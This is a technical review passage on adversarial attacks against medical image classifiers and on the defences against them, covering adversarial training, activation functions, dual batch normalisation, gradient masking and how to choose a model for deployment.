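Small perturbations can make cancer classifiers much less accurate. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, reports that a PGD attack with a perturbation of 0.004, about 1/255, cut accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% for CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% for mammography and from 93.6% to 6.4% for MRI. The networks had to tell whether a lesion was malignant, using datasets of 2,600 lung nodules, 1,696 breast lesions and 4,000 brain lesions. Each dataset had equal numbers of both classes, so all three networks did far worse under attack than random guessing would.

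Adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 42.9 percentage points for CT, 35.7 for mammography and 73.2 for MRI. These figures don't measure how the training affected accuracy on clean images. When the perturbation budget used in training was too large, the networks performed poorly on both clean and attacked images. The review concludes that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance and often trades overall accuracy for robustness.

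### Why the reported costs differ

The size of the perturbation probably explains part of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell further as the perturbation budget grew, and budgets vary even more across the medical studies. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used a budget for mammograms that is roughly a hundred times smaller per pixel than the 4/255 used by Mouton and colleagues. Converting between norms is only approximate, since an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its change on a few pixels.

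The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Infected lungs often show large, hazy patches that a radiologist can see, and a network can recognise them without using fragile patterns. Telling nine types of tissue apart in a 32 × 32 pixel image may depend much more on faint differences in texture. Handwritten digits and photographs differed in the same way.

Dataset size can raise or lower the measured loss of accuracy from robust training. A small training set may reduce the apparent loss, as Tsipras and colleagues found, and a small test set can hide a real one. But a shortage of images can't fully explain the larger losses, because the largest that Mouton and colleagues found was on PathMNIST, which has about 90,000 training images.

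If the attacks used in training are weak, a network can keep its fragile features and its standard accuracy, and similarly weak attacks in testing will not reveal that it is still vulnerable. The network then appears to have become robust without losing accuracy. The networks in Mouton and colleagues' study also withstood AutoAttack, so their loss of accuracy is more credible as a consequence of real robustness. The study does not show that this loss is unavoidable, because it used no additional images or pretraining. The studies differ in attack strength, additional images and pretraining all at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor affects accuracy.

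### Missed patients behind a stable average

The choice of metric can also hide a loss, particularly for rare diseases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease. An ordinary network finds 90 of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy patients. A robust network finds 60 and raises a false alarm for 4%. The robust network has the higher overall accuracy, about 96% compared with 95%, even though it misses 30 more patients with the disease.

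| Measure | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 95.64% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 78.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients found) | 90% | 60% |

The robust network has higher accuracy because it misses 30 more patients but raises 99 fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy shows the drop in sensitivity here, but can make it look small when there are many classes. With nine classes, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 45% for one disease lowers balanced accuracy by only 5 points if the others stay the same.

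AUC can miss a drop in sensitivity because it depends only on how the model ranks the images. Suppose a network gives three ill patients scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three healthy patients scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds all three ill patients. After robust training, the ill patients score 0.6, 0.45 and 0.4, while the healthy patients' scores stay the same. The AUC is still a perfect 1, but the network now finds only one of the three ill patients. TRADES can lower confidence in this way. A lower threshold would find all three again, but only if someone notices the problem and changes the threshold before the hospital uses the model.

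An AUC averaged over several diseases has the same weakness as balanced accuracy. In a chest X-ray model with 14 labels, a fall of 0.14 in the AUC for one disease lowers the average by only 0.01. Mouton and colleagues found the same overall pattern with AUC as with balanced accuracy, so AUC doesn't always hide the drop in performance.

Some of the reassuring results are findings of no statistically significant difference. Balli and colleagues report no significant change in their variant of AUC, and *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant difference in AUC on large X-ray datasets when clean and attacked images have separate normalisation layers. For a common condition in a large dataset, that is good evidence that any difference is small. But if the test set has only 20 cases of a rare disease, one network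 could miss two patients and the other five, and even a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

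## How non-standard components change accuracy and robustness

Most of the medical results so far come from standard convolutional networks, and they may not hold if an engineer replaces a component such as the activation function. Whether a component is non-standard depends on the rest of the network. GELU, a smooth activation function, is the usual choice in transformers, but using it in a ResNet instead of the usual ReLU is much less tested.

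A component can affect accuracy and robustness by three routes:

- **Features.** It can change which patterns the network learns to rely on.
- **Steepness.** It can change how far the scores move when the input moves slightly. Small effects compound with depth, so a component that makes each of 20 layers 10% steeper can make the whole network up to 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times steeper. This matters only relative to the margin, since rescaling all the scores changes the steepness but no prediction.
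- **Gradients.** Training and attacks both follow gradients. Better gradients can produce a more robust network, while worse ones can make a fragile network look robust.

### Why a smooth activation function can help

ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A small change in a neuron's input, from −0.01 to 0.01, therefore switches it from passing no gradient to passing all of it. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argued that this jump hurts adversarial training more than ordinary training, because adversarial training uses gradients to find the perturbations as well as to update the weights.

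They tested the idea with parametric softplus,

(1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx)),

which stays close to ReLU but bends gradually. With α = 10, its slope is 0.27 at x = −0.1, 0.5 at zero and 0.73 at x = 0.1. Xie and colleagues kept ReLU for computing the network's outputs and used the softplus slope only for computing gradients. Any improvement therefore had to come from the gradients used in training. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack at 4/255 and tested it with 200 steps of PGD.

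| Where training used the smooth slope | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using the smooth slope to find perturbations made the training attacks stronger, which raised robust accuracy but lowered standard accuracy. Using it to update the weights improved both. Extra computation with plain ReLU was a poor substitute. A second attack step gained only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and training for twice as long gained 2.6 points of standard accuracy but lost 1.8 points of robust accuracy.

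Replacing ReLU altogether helped much more. The best replacement was SiLU, also called Swish, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With SiLU, the model reached 69.7% standard and 42.3% robust accuracy, which were 0.9 and 9.3 points higher than with ReLU. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 76.8% standard accuracy, so SiLU recovered less than one of the 8 points lost through adversarial training. SiLU mainly reduced boundary error, from 35.8% to 27.4%.

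SiLU also differs from ReLU in giving small negative outputs for negative inputs. To separate this effect from that of smoothness, Xie and colleagues designed a function that is zero for all negative inputs and curves smoothly above zero. It reached 69.4% standard accuracy and 40.3% robust accuracy, so smoothness seems to explain most of the gain. They found more support in ELU, whose slope jumps at zero for some settings. Its robust accuracy was 41.1% without a jump and 33.2% when the slope jumped from 2 to 1. A smooth variant with the same setting lost only half a percentage point.

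Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these results, since smoother gradients should help an attacker. In checks for masking, accuracy fell from 48.7% under 5 steps of PGD to 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, and a perturbation budget of 16/255 defeated the network completely. Both results are consistent with unmasked gradients. However, Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack only in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

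EfficientNet-L1, a much larger network with SiLU, reached 82.2% standard and 58.6% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy after ordinary training was 84.1%, so the loss was 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 for ResNet-50 with SiLU. The activation function alone can't explain the smaller loss, because the network and the training recipe also changed.

### Functions with a learnable shape

SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU when Xie and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10. Training error was also higher than with ReLU, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so the networks had trouble fitting even the attacked images they were trained on.

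Smoothness alone is not enough, possibly because the exact shape of the activation curve also matters. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and varied how sharply SiLU bends near zero. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 47.5% with ordinary SiLU and about 48% with ReLU. The best result, over 49%, came from a sharper SiLU that was still smooth but close in shape to ReLU.

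Dai and colleagues then let training choose the shape. Their function, PSSiLU, is

x · (σ(αx) − β) / (1 − β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The parameter α sets how sharply the curve bends, and β sets how it treats negative inputs. All layers share these two values, so the function adds only two parameters to a network with millions. The results below are given as standard accuracy / robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

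| Network and extra training images | ReLU | PSSiLU |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | 82.84% / 48.46% | 84.10% / 49.27% |
| ResNet-18, 6 million generated | 82.83% / 53.67% | 84.79% / 58.21% |
| WideResNet-28-10, none | 86.29% / 51.95% | 86.41% / 51.47% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 6 million generated | 85.92% / 59.27% | 87.02% / 61.96% |

PSSiLU improved standard and robust accuracy on both networks when used with the generated images. Without the images, it helped less on ResNet-18 and lowered robust accuracy on the larger network by half a point. The paper's text gives that change as a gain of 2.28 points, which contradicts its results table. The images raised robust accuracy more than the activation function did, adding 5.2 and 7.3 points on the two networks even with ReLU.

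The 2021 version of *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* tests a function with β fixed at 0.3. The function scored lower than ReLU without extra images (42.7% against 44.6%) but higher with them (56.8% against 53.7%). Without extra images, ReLU scored almost 4 points lower in the 2021 version than in the 2022 version, on the same type of network and dataset. Differences in training can evidently matter as much as the choice of function.

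More flexibility did not always improve robustness, either. PReLU is ReLU with a learnable slope for negative inputs, so the two are identical when the slope is zero. When Dai and colleagues fixed the slope by hand, zero was the most robust setting. But training produced slopes of −0.41 and −0.46, and PReLU ended up 3.4 points less robust than ReLU on WideResNet-28-10.

Another variant changes only ReLU's slope for positive inputs. Rescaling the weights turns any network that uses it into an equivalent ReLU network, so the two can represent the same classifiers. Even so, its robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 was 45.05%, about 7 points below ReLU's. The gap must come from training or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the table doesn't report variation between runs.

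### RCR-AF

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed an activation function meant to improve standard accuracy and robustness together. Its formula is

(1/α) · ln(1 + e^(−αx)) + x,

applied after clipping x to the range from −γ/α to γ/α. Moving x inside the logarithm gives (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx)), which is exactly parametric softplus. The clipping is therefore the only new part.

Yu and colleagues justify the design with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. When it is low, accuracy on the training data is a better guide to accuracy on new data. Their upper bound on this complexity is lower with clipping than without it. But this doesn't show that the complexity itself is lower, and the bound concerns ordinary generalisation rather than accuracy under the worst perturbation of each input.

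The argument's limit on the slope is also negligible in practice. Clipping keeps the slope of the function below 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), but with the γ of about 66.7 used throughout, this limit is only roughly 10⁻²⁹ below 1. Any real effect has to come from capping the inputs, which at α = 36 can't exceed about 1.85 in either direction.

With ordinary training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RCR-AF reached 96.50% standard accuracy at α = 43, compared with 95.98% for ReLU. With adversarial training, it reached 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at α = 36, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. The RCR-AF results are the best from a sweep over many values of α, and the adversarial sweep used one run per value. Choosing the best result partly selects for luck, although the ReLU figure is also the best of three runs. Yu and colleagues don't report standard accuracy for the adversarially trained networks, so the results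 can't show whether RCR-AF improves the trade-off.

The RCR-AF paper also doesn't compare the function with an unclipped version. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, softplus with a learnable α beat ReLU by 0.8 points on the same type of network, and the learned α was about 27. Some of the gain attributed to RCR-AF may therefore come from softplus, an older function, with a well-chosen α.

The next table shows how little the three studies agree. Each figure is a function's robust accuracy minus ReLU's, in percentage points. All results are for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images and tested with AutoAttack. A dash means the study did not test the function.

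| Function | Xie and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (α = 1) | +2.3 | −3.8 | – |
| GELU | +0.7 | – | −0.5 |
| SiLU | worse | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| ELU | worse | −3.0 | – |
| Softplus with tuned or learned α | – | +0.8 | +2.1 (with clipping) |

Softplus was the best function in one study and the worst in another. This may be partly because Xie and colleagues trained with a one-step attack, while Dai and colleagues used ten steps. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites another study in which a smooth function outperformed ReLU. These results suggest that a smooth function with a suitable sharpness often helps by a point or two, but it would be unreasonable to expect the 9-point gain seen on ImageNet from a small dataset. None of these studies used medical images.

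### Eleven functions and a weak attack

A broader comparison from December 2025 favours ReLU. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained a modified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eleven activation functions, using PGD-perturbed images and images with random noise. They ran the experiment with a fixed learning rate and with one that fell during training. Some of the results follow, given as standard accuracy / measured robust accuracy.

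| Function | Fixed learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.08% / 67.96% | 80.90% / 50.67% |
| CELU | 82.61% / 42.02% | 77.85% / 57.64% |
| SiLU | 81.72% / 38.85% | 80.67% / 45.45% |
| TeLU | 80.28% / 52.40% | 80.68% / 53.74% |
| Softplus | 79.39% / 49.72% | 74.92% / 58.86% |

Dang and colleagues conclude that ReLU is usually the best choice, because no other function beat it on both standard and robust accuracy in these two experiments. But ReLU led in robust accuracy only with the fixed learning rate, and came fifth of the eleven functions with the falling rate. In a later experiment that trained on 21-step attacks, CELU beat ReLU in both standard accuracy (76.87% against 74.37%) and robust accuracy (61.35% against 54.36%).

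The larger problem is how Dang and colleagues tested the functions. They used only FGSM, a much weaker attack than PGD, and seem to have added random noise to the attacked images before classifying them. The noise had a standard deviation of about 26/255, more than three times the attacker's budget, so it could disrupt a perturbation that the attacker had calculated without accounting for the noise. Their 67.96% accuracy for ReLU under attack is much higher than the 48% to 50% that ReLU achieved against AutoAttack in the studies by Dai and Yu. It even exceeds the 58.50% on RobustBench for a similar network trained with 100 million generated images.

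One result looks very much like gradient masking. With HardTanh, a function that is flat for inputs below −1 and above 1, a network trained on seven-step attacks had 59.18% standard accuracy and 59.09% under FGSM with a budget of 8/255. It is much more likely that the attack failed because many neurons were on the flat parts, where the gradient is zero, than that the network can resist almost any attack of this size. The study is therefore weak evidence that ReLU makes networks more robust, but it does show that the ranking of functions can change with the learning rate and the number of attack steps in training.

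### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Batch normalisation keeps the values inside a network on a stable scale. For each channel (one of the patterns that a layer detects), it subtracts the average over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the network uses stored averages instead of the current batch's averages.

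Adversarial training can disrupt batch normalisation, because attacked images may produce different averages from clean ones. Suppose a channel averages 2 on clean images and 5 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.8. A clean image with a value of 3 is one standard deviation above the clean average, but normalising it with the mixed batch gives −0.28, which is below the batch average.

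Dual batch normalisation gives the network two sets of averages, scales and shifts, one for clean images and one for attacked images. All other weights are shared. Each training step sends the clean batch through one set and the attacked batch through the other, adds the two losses, and updates the network.

*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) compared adversarial training with one and two sets of batch-normalization statistics, using ResNet-50 on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 lung CT patches. It used ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255). With one set, adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on the MRI and CT data, and the drop was smaller on the much larger X-ray dataset. With two sets, the AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training on any of the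 three datasets.

The evidence for equal performance is weaker than the size of the training data suggests. The X-ray test set had only 202 images, and the researchers called a difference significant only if p was below 0.001, a strict threshold that makes real differences easy to miss. They also split the MRI and CT data at random by slice or patch, which could put images from one patient in both the training and test sets.

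A larger, more informative test applied the networks trained on the first X-ray collection to 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The network with two sets of statistics performed better than the one with a single set and almost as well as the ordinary network, though it was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema) and partly collapsed lungs. On the original collection, both adversarially trained networks were also less accurate and less stable than the ordinary network for pneumonia, which had few positive examples (2.4% of the images).

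The good AUC was obtained with the clean set of normalisation statistics, but a deployed network has to use one set for all images, because it is not known which ones have been attacked. The study's analysis found that the network behaves much like an ordinary one with the clean set and like an adversarially trained one with the other. The attack results in the main article come from ordinary adversarial training, so they do not show that a network using its clean statistics resists attacks aimed at that configuration. Until this is tested, dual normalisation may offer a choice between accuracy and robustness rather than both at once.

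The study found a clearer benefit in explanations. Six radiologists rated saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the network's loss. For 100 images of each type, they scored how well the map pointed to the disease, from 0 (no relation) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous relation).

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial, one set | Adversarial, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
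| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Training on random noise didn't have the same effect. In a separate check on X-rays, one radiologist scored maps from noise-trained networks 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for maps from adversarially trained networks. This suggests that adversarial training changes which features the network uses, as Tsipras and colleagues saw in their gradient images. But even the best average is below 3, the score for a "definite partial correlation", and the study did not test whether the maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

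### Network size and type

Larger networks tend to do better in adversarial training on photographs. In Xie and colleagues' ImageNet experiments with SiLU, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raised standard accuracy by 4.2 points and robust accuracy by 3.7. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness for medical images* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) found a less consistent pattern in medicine, using 5,863 chest X-rays, about 17,800 photographs of skin lesions and 84,495 retinal OCT scans.

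Rodriguez and colleagues first trained each network in the ordinary way. On the X-rays, a plain five-layer convolutional network had 96.43% standard accuracy and ResNet-50 had 96.90%. Under PGD with a budget of about 1/255, accuracy was 88.37% for the small network and only 0.83% for ResNet-50. The small network also did best on the other two datasets. They recommend that a medical team without the means to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

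The small network may really be less steep, since it has fewer layers over which steepness can compound. But a gap of almost 90 points between two undefended networks should be checked for gradient masking, and the study used only FGSM and PGD, which both rely on gradients. A gradient-free attack would help show whether masking explains the gap.

Rodriguez and colleagues then used PGD to adversarially train four ResNets, starting from the weights that ordinary training had produced. They did not do this for the five-layer network. The table gives standard / robust accuracy and the attack budget used in testing.

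| Network | Chest X-ray, 10/255 | Skin lesions, 1/255 | Retinal OCT, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.01% / 82.14% | 88.14% / 82.37% | 78.12% / 47.28% |
| ResNet-20 | 88.27% / 74.05% | 89.56% / 74.49% | 71.01% / 62.56% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.92% / 72.96% | 88.02% / 80.01% | 62.77% / 57.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.90% / 61.11% | 89.64% / 74.92% | 88.67% / 67.95% |

The smallest ResNet was the most robust on chest X-rays and skin lesions, and the largest was the most robust on OCT. One plausible reason is that the OCT dataset is by far the largest and has four classes instead of two, but three datasets are too few to confirm this.

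Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the highest standard accuracy will probably also be the most robust. This was true on both X-rays and OCT, but among the other networks, higher standard accuracy did not always come with higher robust accuracy. ResNet-50 had the second-highest standard accuracy on X-rays but the lowest robust accuracy, as did ResNet-8 on OCT.

The training and test budgets also differed, with the X-ray networks trained at 3/255 and tested at 10/255, and the OCT networks trained at 10/255 and tested at 4/255. The attacks used about 150 images per class and targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability. With four classes, this can miss errors that are easier to cause. The results for the adversarially trained networks don't include the spread between runs. For the ordinary ResNets, the standard deviation under PGD was often around 10 points,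 so some of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

Comparisons between convolutional networks and transformers are hard to interpret because several things usually change at once. On RobustBench, the transformer XCiT-S12 is 6.8 points more robust on ImageNet than the convolutional ResNet-50, but XCiT uses GELU and the ResNet uses ReLU. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-50 with SiLU reached 42.3% robust accuracy, about the same as the transformer, although they tested it with PGD, a weaker attack than the AutoAttack used by RobustBench. The activation function could therefore account for much of the advantage that seems to come from attention.

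The training recipe could also account for much of the difference, since the improved recipe alone raised ViT-B's robust accuracy by almost as much. A fair comparison would give both types of network the same activation function, pretraining data and computing budget, and tune the recipe separately for each.

### Functions that hide the gradient

Even ReLU can make a network look slightly more robust than it is, because its slope is a poor guide for gradient-based attacks. Xie and colleagues ran a one-step attack on ReLU networks, first with ReLU's own slope and then with the smoother slope of softplus. The switch lowered the accuracy under attack of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 16.9% to 12.9%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 48.7% to 48.0%, although the networks themselves were unchanged. Functions with larger jumps or flat regions can have a much larger effect.

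JumpReLU outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold κ, then returns the input unchanged. In *JumpReLU*, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) proposed replacing ReLU with it in a trained network, without retraining, to block small signals, including those caused by a perturbation. A higher κ blocks more of these signals but also lowers standard accuracy, so engineers can choose the balance on validation data.

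The gradient of JumpReLU does not reflect its jump. With the threshold κ set to 0.5, an input of 0.49 gives an output of 0, and an input of 0.51 gives 0.51. The gradient at 0.49 is zero, even though a small increase would switch the neuron on. JumpReLU can therefore block some perturbations and also prevent a gradient-based attack from finding others that would work.

In one set of tests, Erichson and colleagues created perturbations using the original ReLU network and applied them to the JumpReLU version. For an adversarially trained wide residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 60.43% to 70.25%. For MobileNetV2, a smaller network, it rose from 53.98% to 66.37%. Perturbations made for one network thus worked less well on a modified copy, but this is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about the modification.

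Erichson and colleagues also attacked the JumpReLU networks directly with the same three methods (PGD, DeepFool and a trust-region attack). All three rely on gradients, which don't reflect the jump. The researchers report that DeepFool needed perturbations several times larger to fool the modified CIFAR-10 network almost every time. Either greater robustness or misleading gradients could explain this result. Confirming that the network is more robust would require an attack that accounts for the jump, which these three general-purpose methods don't do.

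A tent activation, max(0, δ − |x|), peaks when its input is zero and outputs nothing when the input is more than δ from zero. This caps each neuron's output at δ, which could make a network more robust to unusually large internal signals. But the slope is also zero beyond δ, so the gradient doesn't show that moving a neuron's input back towards zero would activate it. If most neurons are in that region, PGD may fail even though the network is easy to fool.

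The sign activation is the extreme case. It outputs +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The gradient therefore gives PGD no information about how to perturb the input, and PGD's failure to find a damaging perturbation is not evidence of robustness. Training can't use the true gradient either, so it needs a substitute gradient or a gradient-free search.

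A sign activation can still provide real stability. The linear classifier in the first section had a score of 1.1, which an adversary with a budget of 0.1 could lower by at most 0.35. If a sign activation followed, we could prove from the margin formula that its output would be +1 under every allowed perturbation. If the score were 0.2, the same adversary could flip the output from +1 to −1. The robustness of the whole network depends on how many neurons have inputs close enough to zero to flip and how much those flips affect the later layers.

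AutoAttack is a better test than PGD for such components because it includes Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. But Square Attack can still struggle when small changes to the image leave all the scores exactly the same, as often happens with a sign activation. This also matters for RCR-AF, whose clipping creates flat regions. Its AutoAttack result is more credible than a PGD result would be, but Yu and colleagues did not report an attack adapted to the clipping. An adapted attack accounts for what the component does, for instance by using a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. If a tent or sign network has withstood only standard gradient attacks, its robustness is unconfirmed.

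## Choosing components for a safety-critical medical model

Tsipras and colleagues (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but their papers don't support rejecting an unusual activation function for a medical model because it raises standard accuracy. An engineer who wants to use such a function in a diagnostic network may still hear the plausible argument that, given this conflict, the function probably lowers robustness and should be left out.

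### From the trade-off to the component

The 2018 theorem sets an upper bound on robust accuracy in one constructed task. The bound applies to every possible classifier, whether it uses ReLU or the new function, so it is no reason to prefer either.

The ceiling on robust accuracy also matters only for models that are close to it. In the worked version of the task, the ceiling falls from 76% to 57% when standard accuracy rises from 96% to 97%, but a network with 96% standard and 10% robust accuracy could still improve to 97% and 20%. Ordinary medical networks, such as those of Mouton and colleagues, have almost no adversarial robustness to lose, so the worry that a new component will reduce it applies mainly to models that have had robust training.

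The 2019 identity, robust error = natural error + boundary error, if anything suggests that a component that improves standard accuracy will also improve robust accuracy. Raising standard accuracy by one point lowers natural error by one point, so robust accuracy also rises by one point if boundary error stays the same. Robust accuracy falls only if boundary error grows by more than one point, which is possible, but the identity gives no reason to expect it.

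In the TRADES experiments on real photographs, standard accuracy fell as robust accuracy rose, but Zhang and colleagues changed the weight in the training objective and kept the network the same. In their medical experiments, Mouton and colleagues likewise used one type of network with the same activation function, SiLU, in every model and changed how they trained it. The robust and ordinary versions differed enormously under attack despite having the same components. These experiments measure the accuracy lost by changing the training objective, but they don't estimate the accuracy lost by changing a component.

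Whether an activation function that improves accuracy also reduces robustness depends on how it improves accuracy. If it helps the network exploit faint patterns that an adversary can reverse, a robustly trained model may lose some robustness, but if it helps training find a better solution, accuracy and robustness may both rise. In experiments, SiLU beat ReLU on both measures on ImageNet but was less robust than ReLU on CIFAR-10.

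Lower robustness justifies avoiding a component in a medical model only if the lost robustness matters more than the accuracy gained. That depends on whether anyone is likely to tamper with the images and on how often the images are blurred or noisy. Adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise can also change independently, so a loss of one is weak evidence of a loss of the other.

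The part of the argument that still holds is a good reason to measure robust accuracy as well as standard accuracy before adopting the component. Assuming a loss without measuring it would be a mistake.

### A higher score on the test set

A higher score on the usual test images is also not a good enough reason to accept the component. Rodriguez and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than their five-layer network on clean chest X-rays but did far worse under a small attack.

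The same problem arises without an attacker. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao found that ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean tissue images, but its advantage under corruption varied. Its rate of keeping the correct prediction was 6.3 points higher under defocus and 5.1 points higher under one change in brightness. Under motion blur and the other brightness change it led by about half a point or less, and under changes in colour saturation it was marginally behind. ResNet-50 was still a sensible choice on these figures, but a hospital whose main problem is patients moving during the scan would gain almost nothing from it.

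### How many images must be degraded

Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice between an ordinary and a robust model depends on where the hospital will use it. A short calculation makes this more definite. Let q be the share of images that are degraded, L the accuracy that the robust model loses on clean images, and G the accuracy that it gains on degraded ones. Its average advantage is

qG − (1 − q)L,

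which is positive when

q > L / (L + G).

For the colorectal tissue task, PathMNIST, L is 12.47 points and G is 20.89, so the robust model has the higher average balanced accuracy when more than about 37% of the images are degraded. For the retinal task, OctMNIST, L is 10.30 and G is 33.18, and the break-even share is about 24%. The table gives this average for three shares of degraded images.

| Share degraded | Tissue, ordinary | Tissue, robust | Retina, ordinary | Retina, robust |
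|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75.8% | 70.0% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| 40% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 60% | 50.4% | 57.9% | 49.8% | 65.6% |

At the break-even point for tissue, both models average only about 65% accuracy. A hospital with that many degraded images should probably fix its scanners before choosing a model.

The calculation assumes that degradation is equally common in every class, that all errors matter equally and that nobody attacks the model. It also treats the published accuracies as exact, although Mouton and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals.

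The most important assumption is that the hospital's degraded images are as bad as the simulated ones. If they are milder, and each model's accuracy on them lies halfway between its clean and corrupted figures, the robust model's gain on tissue images shrinks from 20.89 to 4.21 points and the break-even share doubles to 75%. For retinal scans, the break-even share rises from 24% to 47%. Someone who knows how often images are degraded but not how badly can't use the formula with any confidence.

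The comparison also leaves out a third option, an ordinary model trained on blurred and noisy images. If such a model reached a hypothetical 40% accuracy on corrupted tissue images and lost no accuracy on clean ones, the robust model would be more accurate overall only when more than 68% of the images were corrupted.

The same formula works for attacks. The ordinary tissue model keeps almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, while the robust one keeps 57.45%. If the remaining images were clean, an adversary would have to alter about 18% of all images before the robust model had the higher average accuracy. Fraud on that scale seems very unlikely. If tampering affected one image in a thousand, robust training would be worthwhile only if an error on an altered image were more than 200 times as serious as an ordinary error. An insurer might accept that ratio for an expensive treatment, but it would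 be hard to defend for a screening programme where ordinary errors are missed cancers.

### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Average accuracy treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. Of 10,000 patients, 500 have the disease. The table shows how each model would perform if all the images were clean and if all were degraded.

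| Model and images | Missed patients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 40 | 950 |
| Robust, clean | 80 | 1,140 |
| Ordinary, degraded | 150 | 2,850 |
| Robust, degraded | 110 | 1,900 |

If both kinds of error count equally, the robust model's loss on clean images is 40 + 190 = 230, and its gain on degraded images is 40 + 950 = 990. The two models break even when about 19% of images are degraded (230/1,220).

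If a missed patient instead counts as much as 50 false alarms, the loss on clean images becomes 40 × 50 + 190 = 2,190 and the gain on degraded images becomes 40 × 50 + 950 = 2,950. The break-even share of degraded images therefore rises to 43%. A hospital with 30% degraded images should choose the robust model if the two errors are weighted equally, but the ordinary model under the 50-to-1 weighting.

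The break-even share rises here because most of the robust model's advantage on degraded images is fewer false alarms, which now carry little weight. With other numbers, weighting the two errors unequally could favour the robust model instead. The weights should also affect the threshold at which each model reports disease. If missing a patient is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and a model's probabilities are accurate, the model should report disease whenever the probability exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Comparing the models at the usual threshold of 50% could lead to choosing the wrong one.

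### A fair comparison

To learn what a component does, an engineer has to change only that component. This is hard because a new activation function, for example, may need a different learning rate to work well. The engineer should therefore tune both versions, trying the same number of settings for each.

Unequal tuning can make a new component look better than an old one when it isn't. If two components are equally good and chance moves a network's measured accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an engineer who runs the old component once, tries ten settings of the new one and reports the best test score will find an average improvement of about 0.8 points. Choosing the setting on separate validation images, as Mouton and colleagues did, removes much of this bias. Their tuning still wasn't perfectly equal, because adversarial training took roughly ten times as much computation,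 so they tried 32 configurations for each ordinary model but between 12 and 32 for each robust one. A fuller search might have reduced the robust models' loss on clean images, which would also have lowered the break-even shares above.

Both versions also need several runs with different random seeds. With five runs each and the same standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a gain of half a point could still be chance. The results should also report the worst run separately, because a hospital installs a single trained network, and the unstable TRADES runs showed that changing the seed can halve robust accuracy.

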